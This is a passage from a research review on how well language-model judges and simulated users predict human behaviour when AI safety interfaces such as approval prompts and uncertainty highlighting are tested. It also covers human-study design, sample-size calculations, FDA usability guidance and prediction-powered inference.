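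They conclude that the model is better at predicting what the designer intended than what users do. In a test of a safety measure, this could hide the behavior that matters. For example, an agent might show its proposed changes with two buttons, and 80% of people might click "Review changes" while 20% click "Accept all" because they think it only accepts the terms of use. A simulation in which everyone clicks "Review changes" would predict the most common choice correctly but miss every dangerous click.

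Kuric and colleagues also advise practitioners to be skeptical of future models, since they attribute the errors to how language models work. Their evidence for this is weaker because they tested only two models, both from one company, and ran each version only once, after trial runs had shown little variation. The newer model was about a year old by December 2026. PerceptUI's results suggest that training on human data can bring larger gains than changing the prompt. Kuric and colleagues left out such training because they were interested in cases where no human data exist.

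### Finding faults

Models have a better record at finding problems in a design. Specialists do this mainly through heuristic evaluations and cognitive walkthroughs. In a heuristic evaluation, they check the interface against general principles, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing. In a cognitive walkthrough, they go through a task step by step and ask whether a new user would know what to do next. Bougie and colleagues cite research by Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh that compares models with people on both. Human inspectors often disagree about which problems exist, so matching their lists is a limited test. Checking whether acting on a report improves the interface is more informative.

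In *UXBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They built 41 working websites and apps, 11 based on real products and 30 invented. Each model explored them in a browser, clicking controls and entering text. If it tried to stop before testing enough of a site, the software made it continue. The model then wrote a report, which Claude Code used to repair the site.

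GPT-5.4 Mini scored each site before and after the repairs on seven qualities, with 5 meaning no significant problems. The average rose from 3.27 in every case, most with GPT-5.4's reports, to 3.49, and least with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, to 3.41. Six people with experience in design or web development also scored the sites, without knowing which model had written the report. They found improvements of 0.35 points with GPT-5.4's reports and 0.32 with Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

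This is good evidence that the whole process improved the sites, as judged by experts. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the reports, because the comparison was with the unrepaired sites and Claude Code might have made some of the same changes without a report. Differences between the models do reflect their reports, but those differences were small. The automated and human rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.64, and Kimi K2.5, for example, came second in the automated ranking and sixth in the human one. With only eight models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

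One of the seven qualities, whether users can understand the costs, permissions and consequences of an action before committing to it, is close to what an approval prompt needs. The automated score for this quality rose by 0.05 to 0.27 points, depending on the model. The reviewers judged whether a user could understand the consequences, but nobody measured users' actual understanding.

*Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (Mao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different benchmark, also called UXBench, which tests whether models can find specific faults in screenshots of mobile apps. The benchmark has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about eight faults, such as a pop-up with no close button, a message that covers a control, or several pop-ups open at once. The screenshots came from users' feedback, and four specialists checked the answers. Guessing would score about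 40%.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, scored 65.5%. A much smaller model that Mao and colleagues trained for the task scored 79.6%, and its advantage was greatest where layout mattered. It scored 88% to Claude's 55% on messages that covered a control, and 94% to Claude's 66% on stacked pop-ups. Mao and colleagues say that their model surpasses human experts, but their results don't include a human score.

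These are useful things to check before testing a warning on people. A break reminder hidden behind another pop-up fails at the first step from display to action, and finding this doesn't require a study with 400 participants. As with PerceptUI, the best results came from training a small model on examples that people had labeled or checked, so a general-purpose model's score may understate what model judges can do.

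Open-ended criticism is harder for models. Bougie and colleagues compared the quality of written critiques of mobile screens. Human designers scored 0.75, PerceptUI 0.54 and GPT-5 0.37. Some of the models' comments were still useful, but a developer would have had to sort through more poor ones than with human designers.

### From a fault to a safety effect

A developer can confirm most of these faults by looking at the screen or trying the controls. If a judge reports that an approval prompt cuts off a long command, the developer can open the prompt and check. Finding such a fault requires no knowledge of the users, unlike predicting how many dangerous commands they will approve.

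A prompt can pass all of these checks and still fail to stop people, as with the accessibility checks described earlier. When neither of two prompts has obvious faults, the comparisons in this section provide no evidence that a judge could tell which one would lead people to catch more.

A model judge can also score a safety measure as a fault. The UXBench on written reports scores "flow efficiency," which means completing a task without unnecessary detours or waiting. An approval prompt adds a detour, and the 30-second delay that Buçinca and colleagues tested adds waiting, so both could lower the score. The benchmark on mobile screenshots counts a pop-up without a close button as a fault, but a designer may leave the button out to make people choose between approving and refusing.

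Wang and colleagues told the repair agent to preserve what each interface was meant to do, which should prevent some of these mistakes. A developer would similarly have to tell the judge which delays and extra steps are deliberate. The judge could then check whether the prompt works as its designer intended, such as by holding the command until the user answers. Whether the extra step is worth the time it takes depends on how often it changes what people do.

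## Simulated users compared with people on behaviour

A developer could estimate how often an extra step changes what people do by having a model play the user. Researchers have compared simulated users with real people on behaviors such as disclosing personal information, shopping and arguing with a chatbot. None of these comparisons tested a warning on an AI product, but one measured reliance.

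### Using the answer or looking it up

Rel-A.I., a 2025 study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, showed people a question and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, then had them choose whether to use the finished answer or look up the answer themselves. Since they couldn't judge the answer itself, they had to rely on cues such as the subject and how confident the opening sounded. In one part of the study, 50 people made these choices for questions about college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law, with openings that expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty.

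Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, asked language models the study's 90 questions. In their most careful test, the openings were "I'm certain it's," "I think it's" and "I'm not sure it's," and the model had to answer A or B. They recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, and asked everything twice with the meanings of A and B swapped, because models can favor one letter.

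The table shows how often people and two of the models chose to use the answer, averaged over the five subjects. Mistral Small came closest to people's rates, and Qwen2.5 72B was the largest model tested.

| Certainty of the opening | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Weak | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| Strong minus weak | 77 points | 32 points | 35 points |

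Both models relied more on confident answers, as people did, but the effect was less than half as large. A developer who used either model to test whether hesitant wording reduces reliance would have found the right direction but badly underestimated the effect. Across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty, Mistral Small's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 points.

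It ranked the 15 combinations fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But the ranking was easy, because people relied more on every confident opening than on any moderate one, and more on every moderate opening than on any weak one. Ranking the combinations by certainty alone, without a model, would have given a correlation of 0.94.

The effects of subject matter were smaller and harder to predict. People relied somewhat more on answers about mathematics and algebra than on answers about the other three subjects. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by an average of 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have given an average error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that two groups of 50 people would differ by about 3.5 points through chance alone.

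Mistral Small sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. With moderately certain openings, people relied on algebra answers 7 points more often than on philosophy answers, but Mistral Small relied on them 17 points less often.

Wang and Hu also asked four smaller models to state a decision. The smallest chose to look up every answer, so it showed no effect of subject. Its average error on those effects was 4.6 points, compared with 10.3 to 12.4 points for the other three. When most real effects are small, a simulated user that always makes the same decision can appear to be the most accurate.

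Adding personas had mixed results. The personas described how familiar someone was with trivia, how often they checked answers and how much they used chatbots. They reduced the average error in one model's reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but raised its error on the effects of subject from 10.3 to 17.2. A developer who checked only the reliance rates would have thought the personas were an improvement.

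Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, none of the leading commercial ones, and used text-only prompts. Zhou and colleagues had not released individual participants' choices or recorded which openings went with which questions, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings and estimate the sampling error by treating every decision as independent. These approximations make the small differences between subjects uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why the effect of confident wording was 77 points in people and 32 in the best-matching model.

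### A score that ignores the size of the effect

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested twelve models, including several commercial ones. Their benchmark, SP-ABCBench, has 30 tests drawn from 15 studies of people's security and privacy attitudes and behavior. Four tests cover attitudes, eleven behavior, and fifteen relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

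These averages are hard to interpret because of how the benchmark scores behavior. Each behavior test compares how often simulated people do something in two conditions. Let *r* be the rate in the condition where the original study found more of the behavior, divided by the rate in the other condition. The score is then:

- 50 × *r*, if *r* is between 0 and 1
- 50 + 50 × (ln *r* / ln 100), if *r* is between 1 and 100
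- 100, if *r* is above 100

A simulation that shows no effect has a ratio of 1 and scores 50. A simulation scores above 95 only if the behavior is more than 63 times as common in one condition as in the other.

The formula doesn't include the size of the effect in people. If a design raises the share of people who disclose something from 50% to 70%, a simulation that matched these rates exactly would score 54, while one in which the share rose from 1% to 70% would score 96. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behavior tests as examples of high alignment, but such a score shows only that the simulated effect was very large and in the right direction.

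The median score on the behavior tests was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15. In half of the simulations, the behavior changed in the wrong direction or became more common by less than about 15%. Some of those small effects may have been accurate, but readers can't tell which from the score. The tests of attitudes and relationships are more informative because they compare the simulated results with published values.

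The behavior test closest to interface design is based on a study in which people disclosed more about themselves on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored 76 when the researchers described each simulated person only by age, sex, education and income. At that score, disclosure was about 11 times as common on the quiz as on the survey. When the researchers used longer personas written for the scenario, it scored 1, and disclosure was about 48 times as common on the survey.

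The model's explanations also reversed, from the quiz being "clearly just for fun" with the short descriptions to concern about who was asking with the longer personas. An evaluator who had tried only one kind of persona would have had no sign that the result depended on that choice.

Personas written for a scenario gave the highest average score on the behavior tests, 58.6 compared with 56.7 for the next best. But these personas can nearly include the behavior being tested. One example is a man who "accepts app permissions quickly when the app seems useful." If an evaluator gives a simulated user that description and then a permission prompt, the result mostly reflects what the evaluator already believed about users.

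SP-ABCBench also includes the control paradox. In the original experiment, people who could choose which of their survey answers would be published disclosed more sensitive information than people without that control. A privacy setting can therefore make people feel safe enough to take more risk. In some of the simulations, however, simulated people disclosed less when they had control. A developer relying on those simulations could have added a privacy setting without learning that it might increase disclosure.

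Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the lowest overall average, 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0. GPT-5 scored 60.0 with minimal reasoning and 59.1 with more reasoning. The newest Google model tested, Gemini 3.0 Flash, led the behavior tests by almost 8 points, though with this formula a higher score could mean that its effects were more exaggerated. All twelve models are weaker than the best ones available in December 2026.

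None of the behaviour tests involves a security warning. Li and colleagues also left out studies that require long-term records of behaviour, so the benchmark can't test habituation.

### Shoppers who read a list

Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, sent 1,000 simulated users to the real Amazon website, half to the existing design and half to a version with fewer filters beside the search results. Each simulated user had a persona and a shopping task, such as finding a smart speaker for under $40. Meanwhile, Amazon tested the same change on 2 million of its customers.

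The table shows average actions per session. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figures for people who saw the shorter list.

| | People, full list | Agents, full list | Agents, shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Products clicked | 6.96 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Filters clicked | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 | 6.60 |

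People searched more than four times as often as the agents and looked at nearly four times as many products, but they bought less often. The agents used filters almost twice as often as people did. This is a serious mismatch in a test of filters, since someone who never uses filters may not care how many there are.

Lu and colleagues report that the agents' results pointed in the same direction as the experiment on people. Agents made 414 purchases in 500 sessions with the shorter list and 403 in 500 with the full one. They call this difference statistically significant and report a chi-square value of 5.51. But these counts give a value of only about 0.8, and a difference at least this large would appear more than a third of the time if both designs were equally likely to lead to a purchase.

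The agreement on direction is therefore weak evidence. With only two designs, random guessing would have picked the better one half the time. To detect a difference of 2.2 percentage points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 5,000 agents per design, or 10,000 in total. Their 1,000 agents cost $2,925, so 10,000 would have cost roughly $30,000.

The agents also worked without an image of the screen, a limitation described earlier for some evaluators. Software turned each page into a structured list of products, prices, ratings and filters, and left out advertisements, banners and other material the researchers considered irrelevant. In a similar test of a safety warning, the software might discard the warning as a banner.

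Lu and colleagues present the system as a way to try out ideas before testing them on people, not as a replacement for those tests. It could help show whether a new design stops shoppers from completing a purchase, but predicting which of two working designs sells slightly more is much harder.

### Simulated users who know too much

Over-reliance depends on whether people dispute an AI system's mistakes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares simulated users with people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said, then had models write the user's next message and compared it with the one the person sent.

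The table shows how often the next message pushed back, for example by doubting the assistant or insisting on the user's own view.

| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 20 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6 points |

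The Claude results come from only 200 conversations, in which real users behaved much as they did in the full set. These recent models differed greatly. Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user. Opus reacted to the assistant's stance, as people did, but pushed back more than twice as often. Much of Opus's error would cancel out in a comparison of two versions of an assistant.

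Luna's replies depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another model had judged wrong, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

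Luna would make over-reliance look rare even without a warning, as would a simulated user that spots every dangerous command. Huang partly corrected this by instructing Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The difference between challenges and endorsements then rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in the same conversations. But Luna still pushed back much more often when the assistant was wrong, and the instruction had specified the reaction that Huang was measuring.

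Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs and apparently helped it write like a user, but didn't make its pushback more sensitive to the assistant's stance.

The exact figures are uncertain, partly because language models decided what counted as pushback and which claims were correct. Luna also often replied to a challenge with something like "I meant...", and about half of these replies seem to have been disguised insistence. Counting those as pushback would shrink the gap between Luna's sensitivity and people's from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

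### Whose mistakes the simulation finds

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found a related problem when they tested a customer service agent. They chose 18 tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which one model acts as the agent and another plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The tasks varied in difficulty, measured by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers. They then had real people play the customer. The agent was GPT-4o, from 2024, in every case.

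The agent's average success rate was similar with simulated customers (50%) and with people in the United States (45%), but at individual levels of difficulty the two rates differed by an average of 15 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

Part of the first gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each one only five times with simulated customers, so the agent may have failed a task all five times by chance and might sometimes succeed if the task were simulated again. Chance can't easily explain the second gap. The agent succeeded on about 68% of all the benchmark's retail tasks in simulation, so repeating the simulations would probably raise the 60%, not lower it to 39%.

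The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed both its agent and its simulated customer between tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to see who was responsible. The customer alone caused 40% of the failures in the simulated conversations and 62% in the real ones, while the agent alone caused 49% and 24%. People misunderstood instructions, left things out or did only part of what the task required. Approval prompts and clearer labels are largely meant to catch such mistakes, so a simulation that contains fewer of them will tend to underestimate how much these measures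 can help.

The simulation also represented some people better than others. The average gap between real and simulated success was 12 points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also served the second group less well, succeeding 39% of the time compared with 51% for the first. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would have missed this difference in service.

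Simulated patients have done better in at least one comparison. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reports that a simulated patient talking to medical chatbots behaved more like people acting as patients than standard GPT-4 did, and that the simulated patient's scores were more stable than people's. But real patients may be frightened or forget to mention something important, and a simulated patient could match an actor closely without reproducing either problem.

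### The best case for simulation

The strongest results come from experiments in which people read something and then answer questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They used GPT-4 to simulate how participants would answer after reading each version of the material, then calculated the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions for each of 476 effects. The original experiments had measured these effects in more than 105,000 people.

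The correlation of 0.85 mentioned earlier comes from this research. GPT-4's predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that hadn't been published, whose results GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. According to Steve Bickley of QUT, an Australian university, the research has since appeared in *Nature*, with Ashokkumar as the lead researcher.

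The correlation could be this high even though GPT-4 overestimated the effects. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used large language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. The predictions were 78% accurate overall, but less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. Even so, the study is a reason not to dismiss predictions of behavior just because the best results come from surveys.

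*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2025) describes how Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models. The resulting agents reproduced the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their own answers, an agent at this level would match 68% of a person's answers.

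Neither the survey experiments nor the study of interview-based agents tested visual design. Park and colleagues' agents answered survey questions, and the survey experiments are limited because people read the material as their assigned task, as noted earlier.

Accurate agents can also take a long time to build, since interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each takes more than 2,100 hours. A company could reuse the agents for many questions, but it would first have to do a large study with people.

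### Differences between people

Simulated users often vary less than people do, as in the first-click tests described earlier. SP-ABCBench includes a question about whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With personas written for the scenario, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the highest answer on a five-point scale. When the personas described only a general attitude to privacy, 461 did, and far more of them than before mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

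Simulated answers to opinion surveys show the same tendency. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Both errors can occur together if a model gives almost everyone in a group the answer it predicts is typical of that group.

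In the Amazon test, older agents spent more with the shorter list of filters and younger ones spent less. The difference could reflect real shoppers' preferences or what the model associates with age, which is a reason to doubt simulated findings about which users a design helps.

Models are also worse at predicting interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, than at predicting main effects. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A warning would show an interaction if it worked better for beginners than for experts, or better the first time than the fiftieth.

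Simulating specific individuals doesn't always solve the problem. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins, models given information about a particular person, didn't yet reproduce that person's views. Park and colleagues' interviews may have provided better information, but their result was for survey answers and doesn't establish that the agents would respond to a new interface as the people interviewed would.

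### Direction, ranking and size

The results look less contradictory when sorted by what the model had to predict.

| Prediction | Closer to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects in psychology experiments | Some simulations reversed the control paradox |
| Ranking of effects or conditions | Correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in survey experiments | Mistral Small ranked reliance less well than certainty alone did |
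| Size of an effect | GPT-6.1 Sol's pushback differed by 8 points between conditions, compared with 12 for people | Confident wording raised Mistral Small's reliance by 32 points, compared with 77 for people |
| Variation between people | Interview-based agents reached 85% of people's own consistency | 754 of 759 simulated people gave the same answer about shredding |

Direction is the easiest of these to predict but often the least useful, because most designers already expect a warning to make people more careful. They would learn most from a simulation that correctly predicted an exception, such as the medical experiment in which red shading increased agreement with the AI. The control paradox is another exception, and some simulations got it wrong.

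Simulated effects can be too large or too small. GPT-4's predictions for survey experiments were too large on average, while Mistral Small's estimate of the effect of confident wording was less than half the real one. Shrinking every simulated effect by the same amount would therefore improve some estimates and make others worse.

A model that ranks hundreds of different effects well may still rank similar designs poorly. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and asked people and models to rate them. The models' ratings resembled people's significantly less than with the original wording, though the size of the drop varied by model. Developers comparing versions of an approval prompt often make changes just as small.

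## Designing a human study and deciding what a model can contribute

A developer can test a wording or a display on people directly. Suppose an AI system drafts replies to customers' emails for a travel company's support staff. Each draft makes one claim that matters, such as how long the customer has to request a refund, and staff can check it against the company's policy documents. The company wants to know whether highlighting doubtful claims would help staff catch incorrect claims without making them reject correct ones.

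### A test of highlighting

The company assigns each participant at random to one of three displays:

- plain text
- text with color where the AI system's uncertainty score is high
- text with the same amount of color in random places

The random version helps explain any improvement. If both colored versions reduce over-reliance equally, the color works as a general reminder to be careful, like the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested. If only the second version works, the color's placement matters. Each person keeps the same display throughout, because someone who sees color on some drafts may assume that the others contain no errors.

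The company plants wrong drafts that its AI system produced and runs the real highlighter on them. If researchers placed the color by hand, it would probably fall on errors more often than it does in the product, which would make highlighting look too good. The share of wrong drafts, 10% here, should also be realistic. If half the drafts were wrong, participants would soon learn to distrust all of them.

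The company asks participants to send accurate replies, but not to rate claims or look for errors. It counts the false claims left in the replies they send (over-reliance) and the correct claims they remove or make false (under-reliance). It also records which policy pages they open and how long each reply takes.

Each person works through 20 drafts in each of five sessions on different days. The company spreads the errors across sessions at random, so that a change between the first and last session reflects habituation or learning rather than harder errors. It also draws each person's ten errors from a larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on ten particular mistakes.

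### How many people to recruit

Suppose staff send 40% of the false claims they see in plain text, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. The usual formula for the number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With rates of 0.4 and 0.3, the formula gives about 355 people per group if each person makes one decision about a false claim.

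Each participant in this study makes ten such decisions, but ten decisions by one person contain less information than one decision each by ten people. Someone who sends the first false claim unchecked will probably send others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a person's decisions are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person always accepts errors or always catches them. With *m* decisions per person, the number of people becomes:

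n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

The table shows the number of people per group.

| False claims per person | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 | 355 | 355 |
| 2 | 195 | 231 | 266 |
| 10 | 67 | 131 | 195 |
| 50 | 42 | 111 | 181 |

If ρ is 0.3, the company needs 131 people per group, or 393 in total. Going from ten false claims to fifty would reduce each group by only 20 people but take five times as long.

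If the company wrongly treated the decisions as independent, it would recruit only 36 people per group, and a correct analysis would then have about a 31% chance of detecting the effect. An analysis that also treated the decisions as independent would find a significant effect about 31% of the time even if highlighting did nothing.

131 people per group might not be enough for the company's other questions. If random color reduced over-reliance to 35% and informative color reduced it to 30%, the company would need about 500 people per group to tell the two apart reliably. Each person sees only two false claims per session, so the estimated effect for a single session would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The study could therefore detect the disappearance of a large effect by the fifth session, but not a small decline.

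Under-reliance needs particular care because 90 of every 100 drafts are right. A fall in over-reliance from 40% to 30% prevents one mistake per 100 drafts, but a 1.1-point rise in under-reliance would add one. With 131 people per group, a baseline under-reliance rate of 10% and ρ again at 0.3, the margin of error on the change in under-reliance is about 4 points. Even if the study found no change, a 4-point rise would remain plausible, which would add 3.6 mistakes per 100 drafts. The company could confidently call the highlighting an improvement only if sending a false claim did at least 3.6 times as much harm as spoiling a correct one.

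### What medical-device makers do

Makers of medical devices already test interfaces on people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance document *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) describes how to find out whether people can use a device without serious mistakes. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, advises companies to be ready to share their results because reviewers expect to see them.

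The FDA's original 2016 version says that participants should represent the intended users, with at least 15 from each distinct user population. Doctors and untrained patients, for example, are distinct populations if both will use the device. The manufacturer's own employees generally shouldn't take part. Participants must use the final design under realistic conditions, which can include dim lighting, several alarms or other work.

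The FDA revised the guidance on August 3, 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, reports that the FDA's list of changes consists of updated definitions, a revised documentation section and the removal of a report outline. That list includes no change to the minimum of 15. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core expectations as unchanged, including tests with representative users from each distinct population.

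The sample size of 15 comes partly from an experiment by Faulkner with 60 users of one program. Each of 100 samples of 15 users found at least 90% of the program's known problems, and the average was 97%. The FDA warns that this may not hold for other devices, and says the test is for finding faults and their causes, not for measuring how often they occur. If 15 people use an approval prompt and none of them makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. A test of this size could show that people can't find the "Refuse" button, but is too small to show that a new prompt reduces over-reliance by 10 points.

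AI developers could still adopt several of the FDA's rules. Researchers should watch people perform critical tasks, not just ask how the tasks went, because someone may make several errors without noticing any. Participants shouldn't think aloud in the final test, since people don't normally work that way. If a manufacturer responds to a failed test by rewriting the instructions, it has to show with new data that the rewrite worked.

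The FDA asks only some manufacturers to submit a new study. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a public FDA briefing, explains how companies decide whether they need one. They consider whether a mistake could cause serious harm, how complex the interface is, how people have used similar ones and whether existing safeguards are adequate. A simple new blood lancet may need only a written justification, while an infusion pump that gets a touchscreen and new menus needs a test.

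One of the briefing's examples would transfer poorly to AI safety measures. If a company improves the algorithm in lesion-detection software without changing the interface, the FDA asks only for a short summary of the human-factors evaluation. But a new language model can change whether highlighting helps, even if the highlighting looks the same, because the model may make fewer errors or express uncertainty in different places.

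### Combining people with model predictions

Language models might reduce the number of people a study needs. A company could have a model predict the behavior of thousands of users, then use a smaller group of real participants to correct the predictions. This is called prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces its logic to older survey sampling methods.

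Let *Y* be what a person does, *f* the model's prediction for that person, *n* the number of participants and *N* the number of other users for whom there are only predictions. The estimate is:

estimate = average of f among the N users + average of (Y − f) among the n participants

Suppose the model predicts that users outside the study will send 25% of false claims. It predicted 27% for the real participants, but they sent 38%. Adding the 11-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 36%. The model's average error doesn't bias this estimate, provided that the participants and the users outside the study come from the same population.

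The variance, which determines the margin of error, is:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

More predictions shrink the first term, but only more people or better predictions shrink the second. A bad model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human data alone. If the model's predictions vary as much as people's behavior but are unrelated to it, the company would need twice as many people to match that precision.

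A weight, λ, fixes this:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of f among the N users − average of f among the n participants)

When the predictions are useless, the best weight is 0, and the company uses only its human data. The weight also corrects for scale, so if people's behavior varies twice as much as the predictions but in the same pattern, the best weight is about 2.

With the best weight and unlimited predictions, the variance is Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and behavior. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives from this that the number of people needed falls by a fraction of about r². The table applies this result to a study in which each person makes one decision.

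| Correlation | What each person is worth | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 355 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 323 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 266 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 128 |

The savings are small unless the model predicts individual decisions well. If people send 40% of false claims, a model that correctly identifies 75% of the claims they send and 75% of those they catch has a correlation of only about 0.49 with their decisions. A correlation of 0.79 requires 90% accuracy on both.

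The 0.85 correlation that GPT-4 achieved across survey experiments measured whether the model could tell large effects from small ones. The correlation needed here depends on whether the model can predict which people will send which false claims, separately for each display. A simulation in which nearly everyone behaves the same way could be right about the average and still barely reduce the amount of human data needed.

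None of the comparisons described earlier gives this correlation for people's responses to a safety warning, so the company would have to estimate it in a pilot study. If a pilot with 100 people measured a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 0.65. Each participant would then provide as much information as 1.1 to 1.7 participants in a study without the model. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a model's value differently, by its "equivalent sample size", which is the amount of human data that an algorithm trained for the task would need to predict as well as the language model.

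The method also requires new human data for each display. A correction learned from staff who saw plain text doesn't measure how wrong the model is about staff who see highlighting. If the company used the same correction for both, it would be assuming that the model's errors don't depend on the design, which the study needs to check.

### When a corrected judge beats people alone

A model can also score the results. In the travel company's study, 393 people would write 39,300 replies, which someone has to check for false claims. An LLM judge could read them all, with people checking a sample.

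The judge's mistakes would usually shrink the measured effect. Suppose it flags 90% of the replies that still contain a false claim (its sensitivity) and clears 70% of those that don't (its specificity). If the true rate falls from 40% to 30%, the measured rate will fall from 54% to 48%, a drop of 6 points instead of 10.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and then undo the error:

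corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this turns 54% back into 40% and 48% back into 30%.

But the correction requires human labels, and the company could instead estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate for the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judge scores. If both are 90%, the corrected judge is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%.

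On Chatbot Arena, people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges tested on it was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 Mini was accurate enough. The best judges of late 2026 may do better. Checking a reply for one known false claim is also probably easier than predicting which answer someone will prefer.

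This result is consistent with the finding that optimally weighted predictions don't reduce precision in large samples, because the two methods use human labels differently. Lee and colleagues use them only to learn how often the judge errs, while the weighted method also uses them as direct evidence about the rate. For a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 85% accurate on both kinds of reply, their correction needs about 4% more human labels than using human labels alone, while the weighted method needs 49% fewer.

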